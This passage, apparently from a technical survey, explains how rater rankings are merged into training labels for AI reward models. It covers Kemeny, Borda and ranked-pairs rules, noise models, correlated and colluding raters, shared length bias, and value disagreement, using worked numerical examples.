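Dawid and Skene's own method avoids this problem by giving each possible order a probability instead of declaring one order true. A rater who contradicts a verdict that is 60% certain counts as 60% wrong. With the same votes, the method's estimates move slowly towards 90% and 60%. For rankings, the calculation has to cover every possible order, which is easy with four answers because they have only 24 orders. Like the simple version, though, the method assumes that raters make errors independently, so it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Raters who share a bias will therefore look skilled.

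Using a single weight for each rater also assumes that the rater is equally good at every subject. Suppose one rater orders programming answers correctly 95% of the time and medical answers 60% of the time, a second rater has the opposite strengths, and half the prompts come from each subject. Both raters are right 77.5% of the time overall, so both get a weight of 1.24, and every disagreement between them is a tie. If a coin decides the ties, the merged verdicts are right 77.5% of the time, the same as either rater alone.

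Separate weights for each subject, 2.94 and 0.41, would settle every disagreement in the specialist's favour and raise accuracy to 95%. But the developer would have to know each prompt's subject and estimate twice as many error rates, each from half as much data.

### Easy pairs and hard pairs

A user asks for the capital of Australia. Answers a and b both name Canberra, and a is slightly better written. Answer c names Sydney. Raters will often disagree about a and b, but few will put c above either of them.

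No value of φ can reproduce this pattern. In the Mallows model, the chance of ordering two answers correctly depends only on φ and on how many places apart they are in the true ranking. If they are j places apart, it is

$$P_j = \frac{j+1}{1-\varphi^{\,j+1}} - \frac{j}{1-\varphi^{\,j}}.$$

With φ = 2/3, a rater orders neighbouring answers correctly 60% of the time, answers two places apart 66% of the time, and answers three places apart 72% of the time. Since a and b are neighbours, and so are b and c, the model assumes the same error rate for choosing between two ways of saying Canberra as for choosing between Canberra and Sydney.

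The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models can give these two choices different error rates, because they use the answers' scores. *A Non-Utilitarian Discrete Choice Model for Preference Aggregation*, by Durand, Pascual and Spanjaard, gives the Plackett–Luce formula. Each answer has a positive utility (e^r, if r is its Bradley–Terry score), and the chance that a rater picks an answer from a set is that answer's utility divided by the set's total utility. The table compares both models with the Mallows model when the three answers have scores of 2, 1.9 and 0.

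| Event | Mallows, φ = 2/3 | Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|
| a above b | 60% | 52% |
| b above c | 60% | 87% |
| a above c | 66% | 88% |
| c ranked first | 21% | 7% |

As Durand and colleagues point out, the utilities express both how good the alternatives are and how reliably voters judge them, whereas Young's model uses the true ranking for the first and p for the second. A Bradley–Terry model therefore can't distinguish careless raters from closely matched answers. A developer who knows which raters are careless could separate the two by multiplying the score difference by a different factor for each rater.

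Durand and colleagues propose a model without utilities, in which the chance of picking the truly best alternative depends only on how many are on offer. If the best alternative is always more likely to be picked than any other by the same factor, the most likely ranking is the one that disagrees least often with the voters' choices, counting pairs and larger sets together. In their example, three voters rank abc, three cab, two bac and two cba. Under Kemeny's rule, abc, acb and cab tie at 14 disagreements (Durand and colleagues list only the first and last). If we also count disagreements over the best of all three, cab wins with 19 against 21 for the other two, because half the voters put c first. This breaks some ties, but the model still gives the same error rate to a comparison between two answers that both say Canberra as to one between Canberra and Sydney.

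Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon stay closer to Condorcet. Voters judge each pair separately, and the probability p(j) of a correct judgement rises with the number of places j between the two alternatives in the true ranking. The most likely ranking σ is the one that maximises

$$M(\sigma) = \sum_{j} \ln\frac{p(j)}{1-p(j)} \times (\text{votes that agree with } \sigma \text{ on pairs } j \text{ places apart in } \sigma).$$

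This is the same logarithm that gave the raters' weights, but here it weights pairs of answers. If p is constant, all the weights are equal and the rule is Kemeny's.

Young's example of thirteen voters, where Kemeny's rule returns abc, shows the effect. The ranking abc agrees with 25 votes, 6 of which compare its first and last alternatives. The ranking bac agrees with only 22 votes, but 11 of them compare its first and last. Suppose voters order adjacent alternatives correctly with probability p(1) and the first and last with probability p(2). If p(1) is 0.6, bac becomes more likely than abc once p(2) exceeds 0.66. If p(1) is 0.84, p(2) has to exceed 0.93. The result is therefore most sensitive to the assumption of equal difficulty when raters are inaccurate.

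When some pairs are harder to judge than others, the majority order can be less likely than another ranking even if the majorities are consistent. In an example from Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon, nine voters prefer a to b, a to c, a to d and b to c by 5 to 4 each, c to d by 6 to 3, and b to d by 7 to 2, so the majority order is abcd. But if voters are right 60% of the time about neighbours in the true ranking, 77% about alternatives two places apart and 84% about those three places apart, the most likely ranking is bacd. This is because judgements about distant alternatives are the most reliable, and b does much better than a against d, which is clearly the worst alternative.

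If d is withdrawn, the most likely ranking of the other three is abc. Whether a or b comes first thus depends on d, which nobody would choose. This violates a condition that Young and Levenglick called local independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of any group of consecutive alternatives to stay the same when the rest are removed. Kemeny's rule satisfies this condition.

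The Bradley–Terry model also puts b first. When every rater judges every pair, its fitted scores rank the answers by total votes, which is Borda's order. Here b has 16 votes, a has 15, c has 14 and d has 9. Bradley–Terry's assumptions about error are more plausible for training a reward model, because it can treat two neighbouring answers as nearly equal or as far apart, while Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon's model uses only the number of places between them.

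### Which rules a noise model can justify

These examples all start with a noise model and derive the rule. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2012, first presented in 2005), Conitzer and Sandholm instead started with common voting rules and asked whether each one returns the most likely outcome under some noise model. They allowed any form of noise, as long as voters erred independently and had the same error probabilities.

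Their test for ruling out a noise model compares the rankings a rule returns for two groups of voters, first separately and then together. Suppose the same ranking makes each group's votes most probable. The probability of all the votes is the product of the two groups' probabilities, so that ranking must also be the most likely for the combined group. A rule that returns the same ranking for each group but a different one for both together therefore can't be a maximum-likelihood rule.

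Ranked pairs, the rule that OpenAssistant used, fails this test. The following margins show how.

| Verdict | Margin in group 1 | Margin in group 2 | Combined margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| d over a | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| c over d | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| b over d | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| a over c | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| a over b | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| b over c | 6 | 4 | 10 |

In each group, ranked pairs accepts two stronger verdicts first, then skips d over a because it would close a cycle, and returns abcd. In the combined table, d over a is the strongest verdict, so the rule accepts it, has to skip a over c and a over b, and returns bcda. Answer a is now last, although it was first in both groups. Kemeny's rule returns abcd for each group and for the combined table.

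Conitzer and Sandholm find that Copeland's rule, Bucklin and maximin also fail. Borda's rule, plurality and every other rule that awards points by position pass, both for finding the winner and for finding the whole ranking. Single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, passes for rankings but not for winners.

A rule can perform well even if no independent noise model makes its result the best guess for every set of votes. Ranked pairs is such a rule, and it performs well under Mallows noise. But we can't use the statistical argument to favour such a rule over every alternative.

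Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, later identified exactly which rules are maximum likelihood estimators for some noise model, among those that treat all voters alike and all alternatives alike. In these rules, each vote gives points to every possible aggregate ranking, and the ranking with the most points wins. Under Kemeny's rule, a vote gives a ranking one point for each pair on which they agree. Given a noise model, the points a vote gives a ranking are the logarithm of the vote's probability if that ranking is true. Conversely, given the points, the noise model makes a vote's probability proportional to 2 raised to the number of points it gives the true ranking.

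Conitzer and colleagues also qualify the earlier result on single transferable vote. The noise model for that rule has to make some errors vastly less probable than others, and they prove that a fixed set of probabilities works only if the number of voters has an upper limit.

The noise model behind a voting rule may be implausible. For Borda's rule, Conitzer and Sandholm construct one in which, with three alternatives and true order abc, voters report abc 37.5% of the time, bac 25% and acb 19%. We have no reason to expect voters to confuse the top two alternatives more often than the bottom two, and the model assumes this only to make the proof work. They regard such models as a starting point. If the noise behind a rule looks unreasonable, one can correct it and derive a better rule.

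Pivato combines these results with a theorem of Young and Levenglick to show that Kemeny's rule is the only rule that treats voters alike and alternatives alike, is justified by some noise model for any number of voters, returns the voters' ranking when they all agree, and satisfies local independence. A developer who accepts these requirements can arrive at Kemeny's rule without starting from the Mallows model. However, Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon's example shows that local independence can conflict with the evidence when d helps to reveal which of a and b is better.

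All of this assumes that voters' errors are independent. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that without independence every rule is a maximum-likelihood rule. For any rule, they construct a noise model in which a set of votes has zero probability unless the rule returns the true outcome for it, so the rule is never wrong under that model. Showing that a rule returns the most likely answer under some noise model is therefore no reason to use it unless the model restricts how voters' errors can be related.

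### When the noise model is unknown

A developer rarely knows which noise model is right. One response is to settle for a weaker guarantee than maximum likelihood, namely that a rule eventually finds the true ranking as more raters are added. Caragiannis and colleagues showed that Kemeny's rule does this whenever rankings further from the true one in Kendall tau distance are less probable. The result also holds if distance means the total number of places by which answers move, or the largest move by any one answer. For all three distances, every other rule that returns the majority order when one exists has the same guarantee, as does a second family of rules based on positions, which includes Borda's. With enough raters, then, Kemeny and Borda give the same ranking under a wide range of noise models.

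The choice of rule can still matter under more unusual error models. In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah allow any distance between rankings. Suppose that raters report the true order abc 30% of the time, bac 28%, cba 28%, bca and cab 6% each, and acb 2%. Some distance fits these numbers. Since 62% of raters put b above a, Kemeny's rule returns bac, and adding raters makes this more certain, even though the most frequent ranking is still the true order, abc.

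The modal ranking rule, which returns the most frequent ranking, succeeds for every distance. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no other rule does so in a very large family that includes nearly all well-known rules. They describe it as suited to enormous crowds, but it is of little use for preference data. Under the Mallows model with p = 0.84, a rater puts nine answers in exactly the right order only 19% of the time, so three raters will usually report three different rankings.

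Another approach assumes that most raters follow the Mallows model but lets a small share of them report anything. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) shows that if each rater reveals preferences among only a few of n alternatives, the unavoidable error in the estimated model grows with √n, while methods that use whole rankings can avoid this growth. This is only a weak argument against collecting just choices between two answers, because the proof uses raters who are nearly guessing, and √n is only 2 for four answers and 3 for nine.

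Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015), in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, do not use a probabilistic model of error. They treat each vote as a copy of the true ranking that an adversary has corrupted, and assume only that the votes are on average at most a distance t from the truth. Kemeny's rule then returns a ranking at most 2t from the truth.

1. The Kemeny ranking has the smallest average distance to the votes, so this average is also at most t.
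2. For any one vote, the distance from the Kemeny ranking to the truth is no more than the distance from the Kemeny ranking to the vote plus the distance from the vote to the truth.
3. Averaging over all the votes gives at most t + t.

The bound holds for any number of raters, and the developer can apply the rule without knowing t. Procaccia and colleagues also study a rule that does use t. It lists every ranking within an average distance t of the votes, since any of them could be the true ranking, and returns the ranking whose greatest distance from any ranking on the list is smallest. For some sets of votes this gives a better guarantee than 2t, but if the developer's value for t is too low, the error can reach 4t.

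No rule can guarantee an error much smaller than 2t. If half the raters report the true order and the other half swap its top two answers, the average distance t is ½, and the votes don't show which half is right. Choosing the wrong half's order gives an error of 1, which is 2t.

This guarantee is weak. If raters get 4 of the 36 pairs among nine answers wrong on average, the Kemeny ranking could have 8 wrong, while using the ranking of one randomly chosen rater gives 4 wrong on average. Merging rankings improves on a single rater only if raters make different mistakes, so that the errors cancel out, and the worst-case theorem holds without this assumption. For example, if every rater reports the same wrong ranking, Kemeny's rule returns it.

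## When raters make the same mistakes

The statistical argument for Kemeny's rule assumes that raters err independently, but raters who read the same answers under the same guidelines will often make the same mistakes. If most raters still favour the better answer, each additional rater adds less information than an independent one would. But if a shared bias makes most of them favour the worse answer, adding raters makes the wrong verdict more certain.

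### How many raters a panel is worth

Let r be the correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If each rater misjudges 30% of pairs, both are wrong on 9% of pairs when r = 0 and 13% when r = 0.2.

Correlation makes the share of correct votes vary more from pair to pair, as it would in a smaller panel. If r is the same for every two raters, the vote share of n raters has the same variance as that of

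$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent raters. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply this formula to panels of AI judges and trace it to the "design effect" in survey sampling. Ten raters with r = 0.2 count as about 3.6 and thirty as 4.4. No number of them counts as more than 5, because the effective number approaches 1/r. Three raters count as 2.1.

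The effective number describes the variance of the vote, but that variance alone doesn't determine how often the majority is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews work by Kaniovski showing that panels with the same individual accuracy and pairwise correlation can have very different majority accuracies. One reason is that raters can share a bias.

### A shared preference for longer answers

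Suppose that each rater picks the better of two answers with probability 0.7 on 80% of prompts. On the other 20%, the worse answer is longer and raters favor it for its length, so each picks the better answer with probability 0.4. On any given prompt, the raters err independently. A single rater is right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4).

| Raters | Majority right on ordinary prompts | Majority right where the worse answer is longer | Overall |
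|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 70% |
| 7 | 87% | 29% | 76% |
| 31 | 99% | 13% | 82% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2% | 80% |

Accuracy peaks slightly above 80% with 31 raters, because some majorities still get the biased prompts right by luck. With more raters, it falls towards 80%, as the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% on ordinary prompts and 0% on biased ones.

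A developer who assumes independence will also be far too confident. On a biased prompt, 101 raters typically split about 61 to 40 for the worse answer. If each rater were independently right 64% of the time, the odds that the majority was right would be about 177,000 to 1.

Merging accurate raters' judgments can even give a less accurate result than using one rater. If raters are right 98% of the time on ordinary prompts and 30% on the biased fifth, one rater is right on 84.4% of all prompts. The majority of three raters is right on 84.2%, and the majority of a very large group is right on 80%.

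In the first example, the correlation between two raters' errors across all prompts is only 0.0625. A panel without a shared bias has the same correlation, and the same average accuracy of 64%, if its members are right 76% of the time on an easy half of the prompts and 52% on a hard half. As this panel grows, its majority accuracy approaches 100%, because each rater is more likely than not to choose the better answer on every prompt. But accuracy rises slowly, and with 31 raters the majority is right 79% of the time, slightly less often than on the biased panel. It takes about 1,700 raters for the majority to be right 95% of the time on a hard prompt.

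Whole rankings behave the same way. Suppose the true ranking is abc, but c is long and confidently written, so raters' rankings scatter around cab, following the Mallows model with p = 0.84. One rater reports the true ranking only 2.5% of the time. The Kemeny ranking is cab as often as an unbiased panel's would be abc, which is 86% of the time with three raters. These rankings look just like those accurate raters would give if cab were true, so estimating φ from them would make the panel look good.

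### What the jury theorems still guarantee

Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's jury theorem still holds for correlated voters if the average covariance between them is small enough (covariance is correlation before rescaling to lie between −1 and 1). *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extended the result to a large class of voting rules that includes Kemeny's. Under three conditions, the chance that such a rule returns the truth approaches 1 as voters are added.

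1. Each voter's expected vote points to the truth. For a single pair, this means that every voter is right more often than not, by at least some fixed margin.
2. The average variance of the votes grows more slowly than the number of voters. Rankings of a fixed number of answers always meet this condition.
3. The average covariance between different voters' errors approaches zero.

The third condition allows a good deal of correlation. If each rater shares errors with only a few colleagues, most pairs of raters in a large pool are uncorrelated, so the average correlation becomes small. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the panel with easy and hard prompts, the correlation stays at 0.0625 however many raters there are, yet the majority still converges on the truth.

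A shared bias violates either the first condition or the third, depending on whether we consider a single prompt or all prompts. On a single prompt where the worse answer is longer, the raters in the example err independently, but each is wrong more often than right. Across all prompts, each rater is right 64% of the time, but the correlation between raters doesn't shrink as the panel grows.

These theorems concern very large panels. For panels of a given size, *Monotonicity in Condorcet's Jury Theorem with dependent voters* (Berend and Sapir, 2007) gives general conditions under which correlated voters still benefit from deciding together. The raters who are right 98% and 30% of the time show why such conditions are needed.

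Some mistakes would persist even if every rater were highly competent. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) give the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. If ten jurors have wrongly voted to convict, the evidence is probably misleading, so the eleventh will probably make the same mistake. Jurors' votes are therefore dependent given the truth, even though they are independent given the evidence.

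Let π be the probability that the evidence points to the truth for an ideal observer, and let each juror match that observer's verdict with probability p. The chance that exactly v of n jurors vote correctly is

$$\pi\binom{n}{v}p^{v}(1-p)^{n-v} + (1-\pi)\binom{n}{v}p^{n-v}(1-p)^{v}.$$

As n grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches π. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and π is 0.8 in both cases, even a unanimous verdict from a huge jury can't justify more than 80% confidence.

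The length example reaches the same limit for a different reason. An ideal reader would see that the shorter answer is better, so clearer guidelines or better training could help raters. They would not help if an answer cites a convincing but invented court case that raters cannot check. The developer would then have to give raters more evidence, such as access to a legal database.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) say in *Jury Theorems* that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible is an artifact of unjustified premises. They defend the weaker conclusion that larger groups are more reliable, but whether that holds also depends on how often raters share a bias. The panel in the table becomes less reliable as it grows beyond 31 members.

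### Raters who influence one another

Raters may also make the same mistakes because they talk to each other. *Ranked Voting on Social Networks* (Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, 2015) models voters who discuss the alternatives in pairs. Each conversation gives both participants the same noisy estimate of every alternative's quality. Each voter averages the estimates from all their conversations and ranks the alternatives by those averages. The voting rule uses only the rankings, without information about who talked to whom.

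If all the estimates are equally noisy and no voter relies too heavily on one conversation, then Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs, Copeland's rule, Borda's rule and the modal ranking rule all converge to the true ranking as the number of voters grows, but plurality can fail. If the noise differs between alternatives, Borda's rule and the modal ranking rule can also fail, but Kemeny's rule and every other rule that returns the majority order when one exists still succeed.

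Borda's rule can rank the wrong answer first when one answer is hard to judge. Suppose answer a is slightly better than b but highly technical and hard to judge, and c is plainly worse than both. If 52% of raters put a above b, 71% put a above c, and nearly everyone puts b above c, pairwise majorities give the order abc, which is correct. But per hundred raters, a gets 123 pairwise votes and b gets about 148, so Borda's rule puts b first.

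This advantage of Kemeny's rule over Borda's depends on the conversations being unbiased, so that voters are right more often than not about every pair. Procaccia and colleagues also describe a network in which everyone copies the prior opinion of one central voter. If that opinion is wrong, every reasonable rule that treats voters alike will return it. A developer who knew the network could use the central voter's final ranking instead, because that voter has heard from everyone.

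Braha and de Aguiar simulate less extreme networks, in which voters repeatedly imitate or oppose their neighbours while a few leaders never change their minds. Networks dominated by a few well-connected voters produce more strongly correlated votes and less accurate majorities than ring-like networks. Discussion can also make the majority less accurate than it would be if voters responded only to the leaders. This is a reason to collect raters' rankings before letting them confer.

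### Colluding raters

One person may control several accounts on a platform with volunteer raters, or some raters may agree to promote a particular model's answers. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* warns that a single outlying vote can usually corrupt a maximum-likelihood estimate badly. Under Kemeny's rule, the danger depends on the margins, because changing one rater's vote changes the margin on a pair by at most 2. That is harmless if hundreds of raters agree, but it can reverse a two-to-one verdict. If one of three raters always picks the worse answer and the other two each pick the better one with probability p = 0.84, the majority is right only when both honest raters are. This happens 71% of the time, compared with 93% for a majority of three honest raters.

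In a large panel, honest raters outvote the colluders on two neighbouring answers as long as (1 − c)p is greater than one half, where c is the colluders' share. Under the Mallows model this means that

$$c < \frac{1-\varphi}{2}.$$

The limit is 40% of the panel when p = 0.84 but only 17% when p = 0.6. Below this limit, the majority orders neighbouring answers correctly. Those are the hardest pairs to order, so the majority is correct on every other pair too, and Kemeny's rule returns the true ranking.

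The paper's own estimator is for cases where honest raters are so inaccurate that a few colluders could sway these majorities. It estimates each answer's position in the true ranking, then uses those positions to estimate how honest votes should vary together. It then filters out suspicious votes and improves both estimates in turn. If fewer than 10% of votes are corrupt, the error in the positions stays within a limit that doesn't grow with the number of answers. The proof requires (k/ε)² votes, up to constant and logarithmic factors, where k is the number of answers and ε is the share of corrupt votes. With four answers and 5% corruption, (k/ε)² is 6,400, so the guarantee doesn't apply to prompts with three raters.

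Robust estimation also does nothing about a bias that most raters share. If most raters favour long answers, the unbiased minority are the outliers.

A simpler precaution is to vote in two stages. Pivato cites a 1986 argument by Owen that if voters fall into groups with correlated votes, a majority vote within each group followed by a majority vote among the groups can be more reliable than one direct vote. A developer could count ten accounts that always agree as one vote, though this would waste information if they agree because all ten are accurate.

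### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared bias

On a prompt where each rater is right with probability 0.4, the votes look exactly as they would if the other answer were better and each rater were right with probability 0.6. Collecting more votes makes the 60–40 split clearer without showing which explanation is true.

Afrin and Shihab prove a general version for judges who give numerical scores. Apart from constant offsets, judge j's score for an answer is q + e_j, where q is the answer's true quality and e_j is the judge's error. Adding any quantity h to the true quality and subtracting h from every judge's error leaves all the scores the same. For example, if every judge gives long answers one point too many, the scores are identical to those unbiased judges would give if long answers really were one point better. Identifying the shared error requires either information from outside the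 panel or an additional assumption about its structure.

Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an independent individual part u. With J judges,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

Here disagreement means the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. Only the judges' individual errors affect it, not the error they share, so a panel that disagrees more can be more accurate. For example, four judges with a shared error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.25 have a disagreement of 0.19, and the variance of their average error is 1.06. Four other judges with no shared error and an individual error variance of 2 disagree eight times as much, but the variance of their average error is only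 0.5.

Shared error does more harm when a developer searches for high-scoring answers, because the search favours answers that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab show that if the developer picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the expected overstatement of its quality is at most √(2v log K), plus any constant offset for the prompt. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the judges' average error. Adding judges reduces the part of v that comes from individual errors, but not the part that comes from shared ones. The bound grows slowly with K, and going from 16 answers to 256 raises the square-root term by 41%.

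### Evidence from outside the panel

Known-answer items can expose a shared bias if some of them contain the cue that misleads raters. Suppose a developer gives the length-biased raters 100 known-answer items, with seven raters on each. The majority will be right on about 76, which could look like ordinary error. Separately scoring the 20 items where the worse answer is longer reveals the bias, because the majority is right on only about 6 of those, compared with about 70 of the other 80.

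An expert, or a program that runs the code in an answer, can also check ordinary items, but these checks may be imperfect. When a developer measures judges' errors by subtracting an expert's scores from theirs, the expert's mistakes enter every judge's measured error and look like a shared bias. Afrin and Shihab propose using two checks whose errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The developer measures the judges' errors once against each check and calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements, so that the checks' mistakes cancel out on average. The assumption of independence is most credible when the checks work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate AI judge, since two similar language models may share a bias.

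Controlled edits can reveal a shared bias without an answer key. A developer can pad an answer with text that adds nothing, then have separate groups of raters compare the original and the padded version with the same competing answer. If the padded version wins more often, length itself is influencing the raters. Detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 60% takes about 400 judgements of each version. This method finds only biases that someone has thought to test, and the developer has to be sure that the edit leaves quality unchanged.

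Using varied raters can reduce the effect of a bias as well as reveal it. Suppose some raters are right 40% of the time when the worse answer is longer, while others ignore length and are right 70% of the time. The majority vote of a large panel will be right on these prompts as long as fewer than two thirds of the raters have the bias. Pivato notes that negative correlation, where one rater tends to be right when another is wrong, helps even more. Three raters with a pairwise correlation of r = −0.1 count as 3.75 independent ones. But raters with different backgrounds can still share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

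### Tracking the label and the bias together

A developer who suspects a particular bias can include it in the calculation. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, do this for quality control, in which a system decides whether to accept an existing label. The system can ask another person or model to inspect the label, get a new label, send the case to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved. It keeps a probability for every combination of whether the label is correct and which shared biases are active.

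In their model, the chance that an inspector approves the label is σ(w + Δ) if it is correct and σ(−w + Δ) if it is wrong. Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, w measures the inspector's accuracy, and Δ is the shift caused by the bias. Suppose w = 1 and an active bias favours the label with Δ = 2. An inspector then approves a correct label 73% of the time when the bias is inactive, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and a wrong label just as often when it is active, since σ(−1 + 2) = σ(1), so no number of inspections can distinguish these two explanations.

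Suppose the label starts with a 70% chance of being correct, and the bias has an independent 30% chance of being active. Twenty inspections then produce 15 approvals and 5 rejections. If we assume there is no bias and treat the inspections as independent evidence, the probability that the label is correct rises to more than 99.99%. If we include the bias in the model, that probability rises only to about 85%, and more inspections with the same approval rate will not change it much.

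A fresh label can help tell correct labels from wrong ones if the bias affects it less. If w is still 1 but Δ is only 1, a new rater agrees with a correct, unbiased label 73% of the time and with a wrong, biased one 50% of the time. If the new rater has the same accuracy and bias as the inspectors, the fresh label is no more informative than another inspection.

In experiments where shared bias made repeated inspection unreliable, this method reduced the expected loss from errors and checking by an average of 4.65%, compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. Planning several steps ahead instead of one reduced it by an average of 10.05%. These gains are modest. The proof that the method chooses the best action assumes that the strength of each bias is known, so someone has to measure the bias, with known answers or controlled edits, before the method can correct for it.

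### The rater-state hypothesis

Working conditions may also bias raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that sustained stress could change which answers raters prefer. They propose an audit plan but report no evidence that this has happened in any model's training data.

One proposed cause of shared mistakes is strain that workers carry over from labelling disturbing content to ranking answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from preference ranking. They propose that strained raters might reward answers that offer immediate, intense emotional validation, and they list measurable features of such answers. No one has yet shown that those features can be measured reliably.

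A persistent shift in raters' states can change the majority's choice even when raters' errors are uncorrelated. Suppose each rater prefers the more comforting of two answers 45% of the time when rested and 65% when strained, and makes half of all judgements under strain. The overall rate is 55%, so the majority in a large group will almost always choose the comforting answer, even if each rater's state varies independently. If the whole group is under strain at the same time, their errors will also be correlated, and the effective number of raters will fall.

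Preference datasets often include timestamps but rarely record workload, breaks or what raters saw beforehand. The paper sets out five testable predictions, some of which require data that only the companies hold. It also describes a planned pilot study of publicly available models. Their answers could show the predicted style, but that would not by itself establish that strained raters caused it.

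## When raters disagree without being mistaken

Suppose a user asks for a eulogy, and answer a is short and plain, answer c is long and ornate, and answer b is in between. A rater who likes plain writing ranks them abc, and one who likes ornate writing ranks them cba. Both may have read all three answers carefully. Under the statistical argument for Kemeny's rule, at least one of them is still mistaken, because the argument assumes a single true ranking and attributes every departure from it to error.

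Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, object to maximum-likelihood methods for this reason. They argue that such methods suit people who perceive a common truth with noise, but that people who judge AI answers can have "legitimate differences of opinion" that come from different values or priorities. Where preferences differ in this way, they would instead choose a rule by the axioms it satisfies. Halpern and colleagues restate the objection in their 2026 survey and add that a developer who merges such judgements is doing more than estimation. The merged result fixes a trade-off between competing values without anyone having to state it.

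### Which question the raters answer

The objection doesn't apply to every prompt. An answer that names Canberra as Australia's capital is better than one that names Sydney, whatever the rater's values. Halpern and colleagues grant that methods with a single reward model have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues criticise the assumption that everyone wants the same thing, but they accept that one model for all users may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

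Guidelines can create a correct order where raters would otherwise differ only in taste. If the guidelines ask for plain eulogies, a rater who loves ornate ones can still see that a comes first. OpenAssistant's guidelines, which told rankers to set their own opinions aside, were of this kind. The order is correct only relative to the guidelines, but that is enough for the maximum-likelihood argument, because its derivation doesn't depend on where the true ranking comes from.

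*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) provides some evidence that instructions matter. The researchers used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, which lets them estimate how much of the variation in scores depends on the prompt and answer, and how much on something hidden, such as the rater's standard. The prompt and answer accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data, 77% in the harmlessness data and 53% in the two combined. A second version of the model gave 63%, 53% and 41%. The percentages evidently depend on the model, but mixing the instructions lowered them both times. The measure can't show whether the variation that remains under a single instruction comes from error or from taste.

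Guidelines also leave room for disagreement. Raters may interpret them differently, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, and an instruction to prefer the more helpful eulogy leaves most of the judgment to the rater. Halpern and colleagues note that when a model is trained on a written "constitution" of principles, choosing the principles is itself a way of aggregating preferences, and applying them takes discretion when they conflict. Guidelines can likewise move a dispute over values from the raters to the people who write the guidelines, without resolving it.

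Condorcet's argument requires a question that has the same answer no matter who is asked, so guidelines are not strictly necessary. "Which eulogy would most users like best?" is such a question. If 60% of users prefer plain writing, a rater who answers cba is mistaken about what most users like. "Which eulogy do you like best?" doesn't meet the requirement, because each rater answers about their own taste.

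Raters who are asked which item in each pair most users prefer could answer every question correctly and still not produce a ranking. Users' majority preferences can form a cycle, as they did among Young's thirteen voters. The developer also has to get raters to judge what users prefer rather than report their own taste, which is easier.

Even when all raters judge their own interests correctly, the majority can also reject the answer that does users the most good on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant makes the answer 1 unit less useful to 80% of users and 20 units more useful to the other 20%. Average usefulness rises by 3.2 units, but users vote four to one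 against mentioning the grant. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

Whether a true ranking exists depends partly on the question the developer asks raters. If raters report personal preferences, there is no true ranking for maximum likelihood to estimate, but the calculation still produces a ranking.

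### Two groups that make no mistakes

Suppose that 60% of raters report abc for the eulogies, 40% report cba, and none of them has misjudged anything. The average distance from the raters' rankings is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for abc, 1.4 for bac and acb, 1.6 for bca and cab, and 1.8 for cba, so Kemeny's rule returns abc. It would also return abc if the split were 51 to 49, when the average distance would be 1.47 for abc and 1.53 for cba.

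To fit the Mallows model, we need the φ at which the expected distance from abc equals 1.2:

$$\frac{2\varphi + 4\varphi^2 + 3\varphi^3}{1 + 2\varphi + 2\varphi^2 + \varphi^3} = 1.2.$$

The solution is about 0.72, which corresponds to p = 0.58. The model therefore treats raters who made no mistakes as only slightly more accurate than chance, and it predicts rankings that nobody gave.

| Ranking | Share of raters | Share predicted by the fitted model |
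|---|---|---|
| abc | 60% | 26% |
| bac | 0% | 19% |
| acb | 0% | 19% |
| bca | 0% | 13% |
| cab | 0% | 13% |
| cba | 40% | 10% |

Despite this poor fit, the model gives abc a probability of 99.7% when 100 raters split 60 to 40 and all six rankings are equally probable beforehand. That is the probability that abc is the ranking all 100 raters were trying to report, assuming such a ranking exists.

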